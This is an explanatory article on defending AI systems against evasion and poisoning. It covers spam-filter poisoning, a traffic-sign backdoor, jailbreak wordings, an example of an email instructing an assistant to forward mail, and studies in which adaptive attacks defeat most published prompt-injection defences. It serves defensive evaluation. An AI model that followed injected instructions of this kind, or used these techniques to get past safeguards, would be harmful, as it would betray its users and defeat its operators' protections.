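# Usable defences against evasion and poisoning attacks on AI systems

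## Attacks specific to AI, and what makes a defence usable

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose a type of model, a training procedure and a body of data, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs fit the data well enough. Spam filters, malware scanners, face recognition and the large language models behind chatbots are all built this way. A poisoning attack tampers with the data a model learns from or stores, so that its later behaviour changes. An evasion attack gives a trained model an input during use that is crafted to produce a wrong or forbidden output.

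Researchers have studied evasion and poisoning attacks since the mid-2000s and published many defences, but organisations use few of them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, describes a history of defences that pass tests against weak attacks and then fail against stronger ones. Other defences work to some degree, but have drawbacks that the people running or using the system will not accept.

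### Two small examples

A malware scanner may score each file by the strings and code fragments in it, and block anything above a threshold. An attacker can start with a malicious program that the scanner blocks, paste in text from a popular harmless program, and check the score again. The pasted text never runs, so the program behaves as before, but the file now resembles harmless software closely enough to pass. Commercial products are also open to evasion. Vassilev and colleagues list a universal evasion attack, in which one alteration works on many inputs, on the AI malware model of the security company Cylance. Researchers demonstrated that attack, and it led to no known use in the wild. Fraudsters also use simpler forms of evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to check unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts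 to fool its verification by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else.

The spam filter is the classic target for poisoning because it keeps learning from the mail that users sort. Suppose an attacker opens a few hundred accounts, sends them his advertisements and marks every one "not spam". The filter trains on the wrong labels, and the advertisements start to reach other people. This is usually called label flipping.

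An attacker can also poison a spam filter without false labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which the attacker sends real spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter works by counting words. Suppose, with invented figures, that "invoice" appears in 10 of the 1,000 spam messages in the training data (1%) and in 20% of the legitimate ones, so the word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker then adds 1,000 spam messages that all contain it. The word now appears in 1,010 of 2,000 spam messages (50.5%), so it becomes evidence of spam, and the filter begins to reject real invoices. If the attacker does this for enough words, the owner will probably switch the filter off, as the attacker intended.

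### Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), illustrates this with traffic signs. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them to the training data and labels them "speed limit 100". The trained model classifies plain stop signs and speed limit signs correctly, but classifies a stop sign with a note on it as a speed limit of 100. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because hardly any natural pictures contain the trigger, so accuracy on the test data stays the same. The attacker does have to tamper with both the training data and, later, the road sign.

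Evasion attacks on language models are made through text. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. The attack happens after training, when the user looks for a wording that the model's safety training did not cover, such as a role-play, a request in a less common language, or a forbidden word drawn with keyboard characters. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the drawn word means the same as the plain word, but that a chatbot which refuses the plain word may still answer the drawing.

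In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content a model reads, such as a web page or email, to redirect the model against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails contains a line telling the assistant to forward certain messages to an outside address. The attack harms the user, who did nothing wrong. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection because it also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks that the user types in directly.

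BSI also treats these attacks as evasion. Its November 2025 guide applies the term to malicious inputs that subvert or bypass a language model's safeguards, according to *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025). Malware authors have begun to combine the older kind of evasion with the newer one. The security company ESET found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained plainly visible text meant to derail the AI tools that analysts use to examine suspicious code.

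Poisoning and prompt injection overlap when an assistant looks things up in a document store. An attacker who plants a single crafted document there can steer later answers. Planting the document is poisoning because it tampers with stored data, but the model takes in the text much as it takes in an injected prompt, and NIST classifies the technique as indirect prompt injection.

### Why a patch does not remove them

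BSI's term "AI-specific attacks" has a fairly exact meaning. Berghoff and colleagues examined the whole supply chain of an AI system, from planning to operation, and found that many of its weaknesses are variants of familiar IT problems, such as bugs in a software framework or an intruder on the developer's network. They concluded that only poisoning and evasion are specific to AI. That list is a little short because their paper mostly leaves aside confidentiality. NIST's taxonomy and BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) also include attacks that extract private information from a model. These sources agree, though, that AI-specific attacks exploit the fact that the system's behaviour comes from statistics over data.

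Berghoff and colleagues trace the weakness to three properties. The first is the number of possible inputs. LeNet-5, a very small model for recognising handwritten digits, takes images of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, which makes 6,272 bits and therefore 2^6272 possible images. Training covers almost none of them. In the regions it doesn't cover, the model's boundary between "3" and "8" departs from the true one. An ordinary image rarely falls between the two boundaries by chance, but an attacker can search for one that does efficiently. The second property is that engineers cannot translate the model's weights back into rules. The third is that the model depends on training data that often comes from outsiders, as do the pre-trained models that many developers start from.

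A programmer can patch ordinary software by finding the faulty line and changing it, which stops the attack for everyone who installs the update. A neural network has no such line to correct when it misjudges the altered malware file, and retraining on that one file can leave plenty of other alterations that still pass. Poisoned models are no easier to repair. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they often can with open-source code, and that poisoned behaviour can persist through later safety training.

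Language models are difficult to defend because their design puts instructions and data into a single stream of text. BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) therefore called the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, had disclosed such flaws to OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and the science news service idw reported at the time that the flaws were too complex to fix fully. More than two years later, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, BSI was still warning that even top AI providers struggled to defend against hidden instructions.

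AI systems still need ordinary patching because they also run on servers and libraries with ordinary bugs. But according to BSI's 2022 study, IT security methods alone cannot fully protect against AI-specific attacks. Software testing methods do not carry over directly either. The remaining countermeasures lower an attacker's chances, but each has drawbacks for someone.

### A protection people will not use

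Security engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Most are technical, such as keeping the design small, checking every access and giving each program only the privileges it needs. One, "psychological acceptability", requires an interface easy enough that "users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly".

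The best-known test of the idea came a generation later, in Whitten and Tygar's *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They gave novices 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with a good interface by the standards of the day. According to Sheng and colleagues, who later ran a pilot study on a newer version, 4 of the 12 participants succeeded, and a quarter accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Strong cryptography did not help people who could not operate the program. Whitten and Tygar argued that security is usually a secondary goal. People want to send email, not manage keys, and they may give up on protection that is too difficult or annoying. They define security software as usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn what they need to do, can work out how to do it, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using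 it.

Twelve people is a small sample, and PGP users had to do most of the protecting by hand. AI defences spread the burden more widely, including to customers who never learn that a defence exists and engineers who keep it running. A defence is usable if its operators and users will accept the burdens it places on them, and it helps to separate five of these.

### The five costs

Some of the better defences lower a model's clean accuracy, which is the share of unattacked inputs it gets right. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data, usually does this. In language-model applications, the loss of usability can be harder to see. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, analysed 279,000 attack prompts alongside data from harmless users, and found that defences built into the model, such as protective wording in its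 standing instructions, can degrade usability without blocking any requests.

Overhead is the extra computing, delay or money a defence adds to each use. The SmoothLLM defence, for example, runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt through the model and combines the answers, so each prompt requires several queries instead of one. Adversarial training requires extra computing before the model is used, because the developer has to generate new attacks throughout training.

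False alarms are harmless inputs that a defence wrongly blocks or flags, and the false positive rate is their share of all harmless inputs. This rate does not measure the functions lost to a defence. An assistant without permission to send mail cannot leak data by mail, but it also cannot answer the user's mail, however accurate its filters are. Benign utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks a system completes with the defence switched on and no attack under way, reflects this loss.

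Finally, a defence needs people to approve actions, review flagged items, and retest whenever the model or the attacks change. One commercial phishing-page detector sends the cases it cannot decide to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 4,600 such cases and identified only 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by crude means such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

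Josten, Schaffeld and colleagues (2025) propose a comparable list in *Navigating the Security Challenges of LLMs*, a paper from ICISSP 2025, a conference on information systems security. They suggest judging countermeasures by adaptability, compatibility, effectiveness, efficiency and usability. The criteria were designed for protecting people and systems against attacks made *with* language models, such as personalised phishing, but they apply well enough to defences against attacks on models. Effectiveness is the protection itself, efficiency is roughly overhead, and adaptability bears on upkeep. In their literature review, they found a heavy focus on effectiveness and little attention to adaptability, compatibility and usability. If work on attacks against models follows the same pattern, there will often be no figures for the drawbacks that matter most to users.

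### Comparing defences on several costs at once

Defences are compared on one measure of protection and five drawbacks, so there is no automatic way to pick the best one. Vassilev and colleagues use the Pareto front, a tool from economics and engineering. They plot accuracy on one axis and robustness to attack on the other, and mark the region that existing designs can reach. The front is the outer edge of this region. For any design inside the edge, another does better on one axis without doing worse on the other, so there is no reason to choose the inside one. Moving along the front to a more accurate design means accepting less robustness, and vice versa.

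The same reasoning works with more axes. The figures below are invented, for an assistant that sorts a user's mail and acts on it.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Added delay | False positive rate | Benign utility | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 30% | 97% | 0.1 s | 1% | 94% | 2 |
| Old filter | 35% | 95% | 0.3 s | 2% | 92% | 4 |
| Second model as checker | 12% | 96% | 0.8 s | 3% | 90% | 5 |
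| Strict limits on tools | 2% | 97% | 0.2 s | 0.5% | 60% | 6 |

The old filter is worse than the light filter in every column, so it can be ruled out whatever the assistant is used for. Each of the other three is better than the alternatives in some columns and worse in others, so all three are on the Pareto front.

The table does not contain enough information to rank the light filter against the strict limits. Out of 1,000 legitimate tasks, the assistant completes 940 with the light filter and 600 with the strict limits, a difference of 340. But each attack is 28 percentage points less likely to succeed under the strict limits. If *n* attacks arrive per 1,000 tasks, a successful attack does harm *H*, and a completed task is worth *V*, the strict limits are better when 0.28 × *n* × *H* is greater than 340 × *V*. With one attack per 1,000 tasks and a task worth a dollar, the break-even harm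 is about $1,200. A club secretary whose worst case is an embarrassing email should use the light filter. An accounts department where a hidden instruction could redirect a large payment should probably use the strict limits and accept the lost functions. Delay, false alarms and staff time would shift the threshold, and its position depends on the use. Running no defence at all can also be on the front, since it adds none of these drawbacks, and for some organisations it is the right choice.

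NIST draws the same conclusion about accuracy and robustness, and about fairness, which can also deteriorate when developers optimise a model for robustness. It says that in most cases no trade-off is mathematically best, and organisations have to decide which attributes to prioritise. It wants researchers to measure every new defence on all the relevant attributes together and to compare defences on a Pareto plot. It concedes that this makes evaluation more expensive. Published results routinely can't be compared anyway, because papers differ in their assumptions and methods.

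The attack-success column is also the least stable of the six, because its figures hold only for the attacks the testers tried. Saltzer and Schroeder already thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. A defender must therefore plan for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Against such an attacker, a defence that looked good on the plot may lie well inside the front.

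## Why defences that pass their own tests fail against adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it and count how many succeed. Such a static test is easy to repeat, and teams that use the same list can compare their scores. But the attacks are older than the defence, so nobody designed them to get round it. A filter that blocks 500 known scam phrases will score perfectly on a list of those phrases but miss a scam that is worded differently.

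In an adaptive test, the testers study how the finished defence works, build attacks aimed at its weakest part, and revise them after each failure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the defender to settle every detail of the defence before the test, and let only the threat model restrict the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker can see and change, such as how much they can alter each pixel of an image.

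### Kerckhoffs' principle

Cryptographers have assumed an informed attacker since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the enemy captures a copy of the cipher system, an army can change the key much more easily than it can replace the whole system. Kerckhoffs' last rule was that the system should be easy to use, without a long list of instructions to remember.

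AI defences need the same assumption for practical reasons. Researchers publish many of them with their code, and anyone can download the popular filters or buy access to a product that contains one. Most of these defences also have no key, a short secret that the owner could change to restore security, so if an attacker learns which wordings a trained filter misses, the owner has to retrain or replace it. A static test only measures protection against people who don't know that the defence exists.

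### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

The first large body of evidence came from image classifiers. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which is how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's error. The attacker nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the error, computes the gradient again, and repeats until the model gives a wrong answer. The total change stays too small for people to notice.

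Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 programme of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that the defence held against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they added a step, such as rounding or random resizing, that made the gradient useless to the standard attack. Altered images that would fool the model still existed, and the team found them by estimating the gradient in other ways. The team broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

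One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. In its designers' strongest test, the model still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. The designers dismissed a stronger test, over more of the possible random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such a test, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence combined recoding the pixels with adversarial training, and its designers reported a robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone.

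Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, using only well-known techniques. Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack built for a different defence, or had built one so complicated that its parts worked against each other. The robust accuracy of one defence fell from 55% to 37%, but most of the 13 were no more robust than an undefended model.

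Tramèr and colleagues warn against using any of their attacks as a standard test, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also doubt that software can fully evaluate a defence. AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, was run on four of the 13 defences they studied, and only partly broke two that hand-designed attacks broke completely. As far as they knew, no deployed system relied on any of the 13. Image classifiers are still hard to defend. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

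### Twelve defences for language models

Much of this experience was lost when research moved to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. Most papers reused fixed sets of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The defences fall into four families.

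| Family | How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording or markers that remind the model of its real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate model checks what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
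| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't foresee | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

The original papers for most of the 12 defences reported attack success near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested jailbreaks with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For prompt injection they mostly used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant handles mail, travel and chat, and some of the content it reads contains planted instructions. They tested two defences on the simpler text tasks those defences were designed for. The team used automated search for much of the attacking, and more than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison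 favours the people somewhat, because many of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run.

In the AgentDojo tests, the program had up to 800 tries at each scenario, and a scenario counted as broken if any try worked. A figure of 95% therefore means that the program broke 95% of scenarios within 800 tries. The chance that a single try succeeds is much lower.

A static test can also make a defence look effective when the underlying model already resists the attack. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence installed, so every defence that Nasr and colleagues tested with that model had a 0% attack success rate. Their adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

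Keeping a defence's design secret gives limited protection. MELON is meant to rely on attackers not knowing about its hidden check, but the search program beat it in 76% of scenarios with no information about it and in 95% with full knowledge. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who did not know which defence was running and could see only whether an attack had worked. After six rounds of revision, the attacker's success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0% to 28%. Some defences that restrict what the assistant may do held up much better. Similarly, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best in static tests.

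The choice of tasks also affects the score. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard let through 17% of attacks when the user spelled out the whole task, and 54% when the user told the assistant to do whatever a document asked. A benchmark of mostly precise requests would make the filter look safer than it is for people who give the second kind of instruction. *PIArena* (2026) also reports that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on others.

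### Counting usefulness in the same test

An assistant that refuses every request resists every attack but is useless. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the benign utility, and the tester has to measure both with the same settings. Many defences have an adjustable threshold, so a tester can easily quote the best protection from one setting and the best utility from another.

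Suppose an office is choosing between two defences for its mail assistant. The figures below are invented results for 100 attacks and 100 legitimate tasks per configuration.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Defence A, strict setting | 2 | 40 |
| Defence A, lenient setting | 30 | 93 |
| Defence B | 8 | 90 |

On attack success alone, A beats B, with 2 successful attacks to B's 8. The seller of A could also advertise "2% attack success, 93% of tasks completed" and appear to win on both measures, although no single configuration achieves both figures. Now suppose the office requires an assistant that completes at least 85 tasks in 100. It would have to run A on the lenient setting, where 30 attacks succeed. B meets the requirement and lets through 8, so it now ranks above A.

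Real defences differ in much the same way. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence. It completed 58% with MELON and 39% with PIGuard, which had the lowest adaptive attack success of the defences they tried on this model. With Spotlighting it completed 75%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 99% of scenarios, against 100% with no defence. PIGuard and MELON both scored 0% on the static test, so a buyer could not tell from that test that PIGuard disabled far more of the assistant's work. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence but also had the largest loss of benign utility on four of their five models.

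How testers measure utility also matters. Some papers have a strong model compare the answers of the defended and undefended versions with those of a reference model, and conclude that the defence preserved utility if both versions win equally often. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that both versions may be equally poor, and recommend testing on a broad set of tasks with known correct answers. On such tasks, models trained with the defences StruQ and SecAlign lost a substantial part of their general ability. Tests of filters also need to count false alarms, because Jia and colleagues expect operators to abandon a filter that raises too many.

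### Why good tests are scarce

NIST's taxonomy adds that a defence has to withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break the defences they propose. They admit that this is often difficult and slow. One widely used automated attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of about 20 word fragments. People are often better at finding attacks, but a competition with hundreds of entrants is beyond most research groups, and the result only holds until somebody changes the model or the defence.

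An unsuccessful attack is also hard to interpret, because the defence may be strong or the tester may have searched badly. *RAISED* (2026), a method for training models to resist prompt injection, was tested with an adaptive attack that never got close enough to success to learn which attempts were promising. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. That is more candid than many earlier papers, but a buyer still lacks the most important figure, which is how often an adaptive attack would succeed.

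Vassilev and colleagues attribute the difficulty of comparing results to a lack of reliable benchmarks for both poisoning and evasion. Adaptive tests make this worse in one respect, since each defence gets its own attack. Nasr and colleagues say that their figures aren't a ranking of the 12 defences, because they followed the procedure of each original paper. Sharing the attacks would help, but researchers often withhold the code for fear of misuse. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier adaptive attack to compare with their own and found only one that they could run. It broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while theirs broke 6 with at most 25 queries each, so a company that tested its product with the public tool would have overestimated its security.

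Developers who sell AI systems have more reason than most to pay for adaptive testing of their defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its own models, recommends such testing before deployment. It adds that a model trained on hand-written attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario.

### Attackers with limited budgets

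Real attackers have limited time, money and skill, and a defence that experts can break may still take more of these than the attack is worth to an ordinary attacker. Researchers who do adaptive testing mostly refuse to take this into account. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware is far less secure than a cipher, because breaking a cipher would take more computing than anyone has.

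Nasr and colleagues are right about what deserves to be called robust, but an operator still has to decide whether a defence is worth running. They acknowledge that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial testing can close off enough routes to make an attack too difficult or laborious for the people who would try it.

An attacker's chance of success rises with the number of tries. In one challenge from the competition, 11.1% of submissions against an undefended Gemini model succeeded, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. After ten tries, that is 69% without MELON and 4% with it. After 500 tries, it is practically 100% without MELON and still about 87% with it. Attackers learn from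 their failures, so the real chance probably climbs faster. MELON also didn't help on every model. On one version of GPT-5, slightly more submissions succeeded with it than without it.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of the attacker's budget. Their strongest automated attacker tried to make models take actions the user had not requested. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% when the attacker was allowed its full 320. Google's protections outside the model were switched off, and the actions were mostly harmless, so a complete product might do better. But attackers' tools also improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out for 150 tries in 76% of scenarios when an older model ran the attack, and in 34% when Gemini 4 Argon did. An operator who relies on the effort an attack takes therefore has to keep measuring it.

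How much a higher cost deters attackers depends largely on how often they can reuse a successful attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that finding one costs $50 without a defence and $1,000 with it, and that each victim yields $20. The attacker needs 3 victims to make a profit without the defence and more than 50 with it. With the defence, attacking a small firm's own assistant with 30 customers loses money, but an attack on a mail assistant with millions of users can pass 50 victims in minutes, so the defence makes little difference there.

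An attacker's limited budget is therefore a good reason to accept a breakable defence when each try is costly or visible (for example, because the operator limits queries and closes suspicious accounts) and a successful attack works on few other targets. It is a poor reason when the attacker can practise unseen on a downloaded copy of the filter or a purchased copy of the product, or when a single success pays enough to justify the expense. For instance, someone trying to redirect a $100,000 payment will readily spend $1,000 on rehearsals.

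## Training models to resist altered inputs, and what it costs in accuracy and computing

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. It was one of the few image defences that kept a useful share of their robustness when Athalye and colleagues attacked them in 2018. It does not depend on hiding anything from the attacker, but it slows training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

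### The inner search and the outer update

Training relies on a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the average of the *highest* loss that an attacker could cause on each example. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the objective as a minimum around a maximum:

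min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *c* of *L*(*x* + *c*, *y*; *θ*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for a training input, *y* for its correct label, *c* for the attacker's change and *L* for the loss. The developer must choose which changes the model should resist. For images, a common choice is any change that moves each pixel by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale, usually written as ε = 8/255.

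Nobody can try every permitted change, so the developer searches for a damaging one. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which attackers also use against image classifiers. It starts from a random change within the limit, adjusts the pixels in *k* small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any pixel that goes past the limit back to it.

For example, a pixel might have brightness 120, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 121 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, which is over the limit, so the search sets it to 128. After this inner search, the developer makes the outer update, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered image with its correct label. The procedure repeats on the next batch because the new weights have new weak points.

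### Cost in computing

An ordinary training step runs the model forwards on a batch of examples, then backwards to work out how the weights should change. Each search step needs the same two passes to work out how the pixels should change. Adversarial training with *k* search steps per update therefore takes about *k* + 1 times as much computing as ordinary training. With ten search steps, a one-day run would take about eleven days.

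The measured increase can be smaller, because some of the work, such as loading data, doesn't grow with the search. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used five search steps, for which the rule predicts that training takes six times as long. Their training runs took 3.0 to 4.5 times as long as ordinary ones. The 3.0 figure came from a version that altered only part of the training data.

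An attacker runs one search per attack, while the developer runs a search on every example in every pass through the data. With 50,000 images, 100 passes and ten steps per search, training requires 50 million search steps. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) found that attackers can often generate altered inputs in linear time, or time proportional to the size of the problem, and concluded that this gives them a computing advantage over defenders. He also reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

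Developers can reduce the extra computing by taking a single search step, which only doubles the computing of ordinary training, or by training a model normally first and then fine-tuning it with adversarial training. The single step is risky because a model can learn to resist it and still fail against a longer search. For the same reason, a robustness test should use a more thorough search than the training did. Li and colleagues trained with 5 steps and tested with 20.

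### Why accuracy on ordinary inputs falls

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training examples are few. Tsipras and colleagues found this when they trained image classifiers on data sets of different sizes, and the gain was clearest for handwritten digits. The altered images worked as extra training data. As the data sets grew, this benefit shrank, and the adversarially trained models became less accurate than ordinary ones. The loss was larger when the developer allowed for larger changes to the images, and it remained when the training batches included unaltered images.

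They attribute this to models learning two sorts of pattern, those that survive an attacker's changes and those that do not. They prove that this can force a trade-off, using an invented classification problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct class with probability *p*, say 0.95, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean a tiny distance η from zero, on the side of the correct class.

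A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all of them is very accurate. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so an ordinary classifier will rely on the average because it gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

An attacker might shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06. That is much smaller than the natural spread of 1, but it moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. Their average then gives the wrong class more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is always either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

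The theorem applies to any classifier for this problem, however it is trained. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*) against an attacker who can shift features by 2η or more. For *p* = 0.95, a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary inputs right (δ = 0.01) gets at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19% right under attack.

The reason is how the classifier handles inputs whose strong and weak features point to different classes. In ordinary data, this happens about 5% of the time, when the strong feature is wrong, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, so they conflict with the strong feature in the 95% of inputs where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the natural ones, so it again follows the strong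 feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. At 96% clean accuracy it is 76%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% both with and without an attack. In this example, an operator who accepts four more errors per hundred ordinary inputs can raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training does not find this compromise. For a standard type of linear classifier, it gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives *p* for both.

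### How far more data and larger models help

Unlimited data would not help with the invented problem, because no classifier for it is both highly accurate and robust. People easily recognise objects in slightly altered photographs, which suggests that such a classifier does exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a model will lose accuracy when it has to give up those patterns.

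Other researchers attribute the loss in accuracy partly to insufficient data and model size, and results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, partly support this. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The maintainers test every model with AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, and accept stronger or adaptive attacks from outsiders. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of the unaltered photographs right and almost none of the attacked ones.

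*Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, contains an older copy of some of the entries. A 2020 model that used extra real photographs had a clean accuracy of 91.1% and a robust accuracy of 65.9%. A 2021 model reached 88.5% and 64.6% with a million synthetic images and no extra real ones, so the synthetic images provided most of the benefit of extra photographs. More recent models do better under attack. On April 20, 2026, Codesota's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a third-party copy of three leaderboard results, listed robust accuracies of 66.1% for a 2021 model and 70.7% and 71.1% for two from 2023. The 66.1% and 70.7% models have the same network design, and the 4.6-point gain came mostly from better synthetic images.

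These gains were made on an easy problem, with tiny pictures, ten categories and one kind of change. Even at 71.1%, the model gets about 29 in 100 attacked photographs wrong. The 2020 model also makes about nine mistakes per hundred ordinary photographs, compared with about five for an undefended model. More data and larger networks also require more computing, which this kind of training then multiplies by *k* + 1. A company with a modest budget can download one of these models for CIFAR-10, but it would have to pay to train one on its own data.

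### Randomised smoothing

A leaderboard figure can stop being valid if somebody finds a better attack. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee, and RobustBench cites the 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues as an example of such a defence. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise in each pixel independently follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

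A small change to the input cannot alter this vote very much, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered image largely overlap. Let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning answer. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *r*, that probability stays at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The winning answer keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius:

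*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. At a distance of 0.5, the winning answer would still get at least about 91% of the votes.

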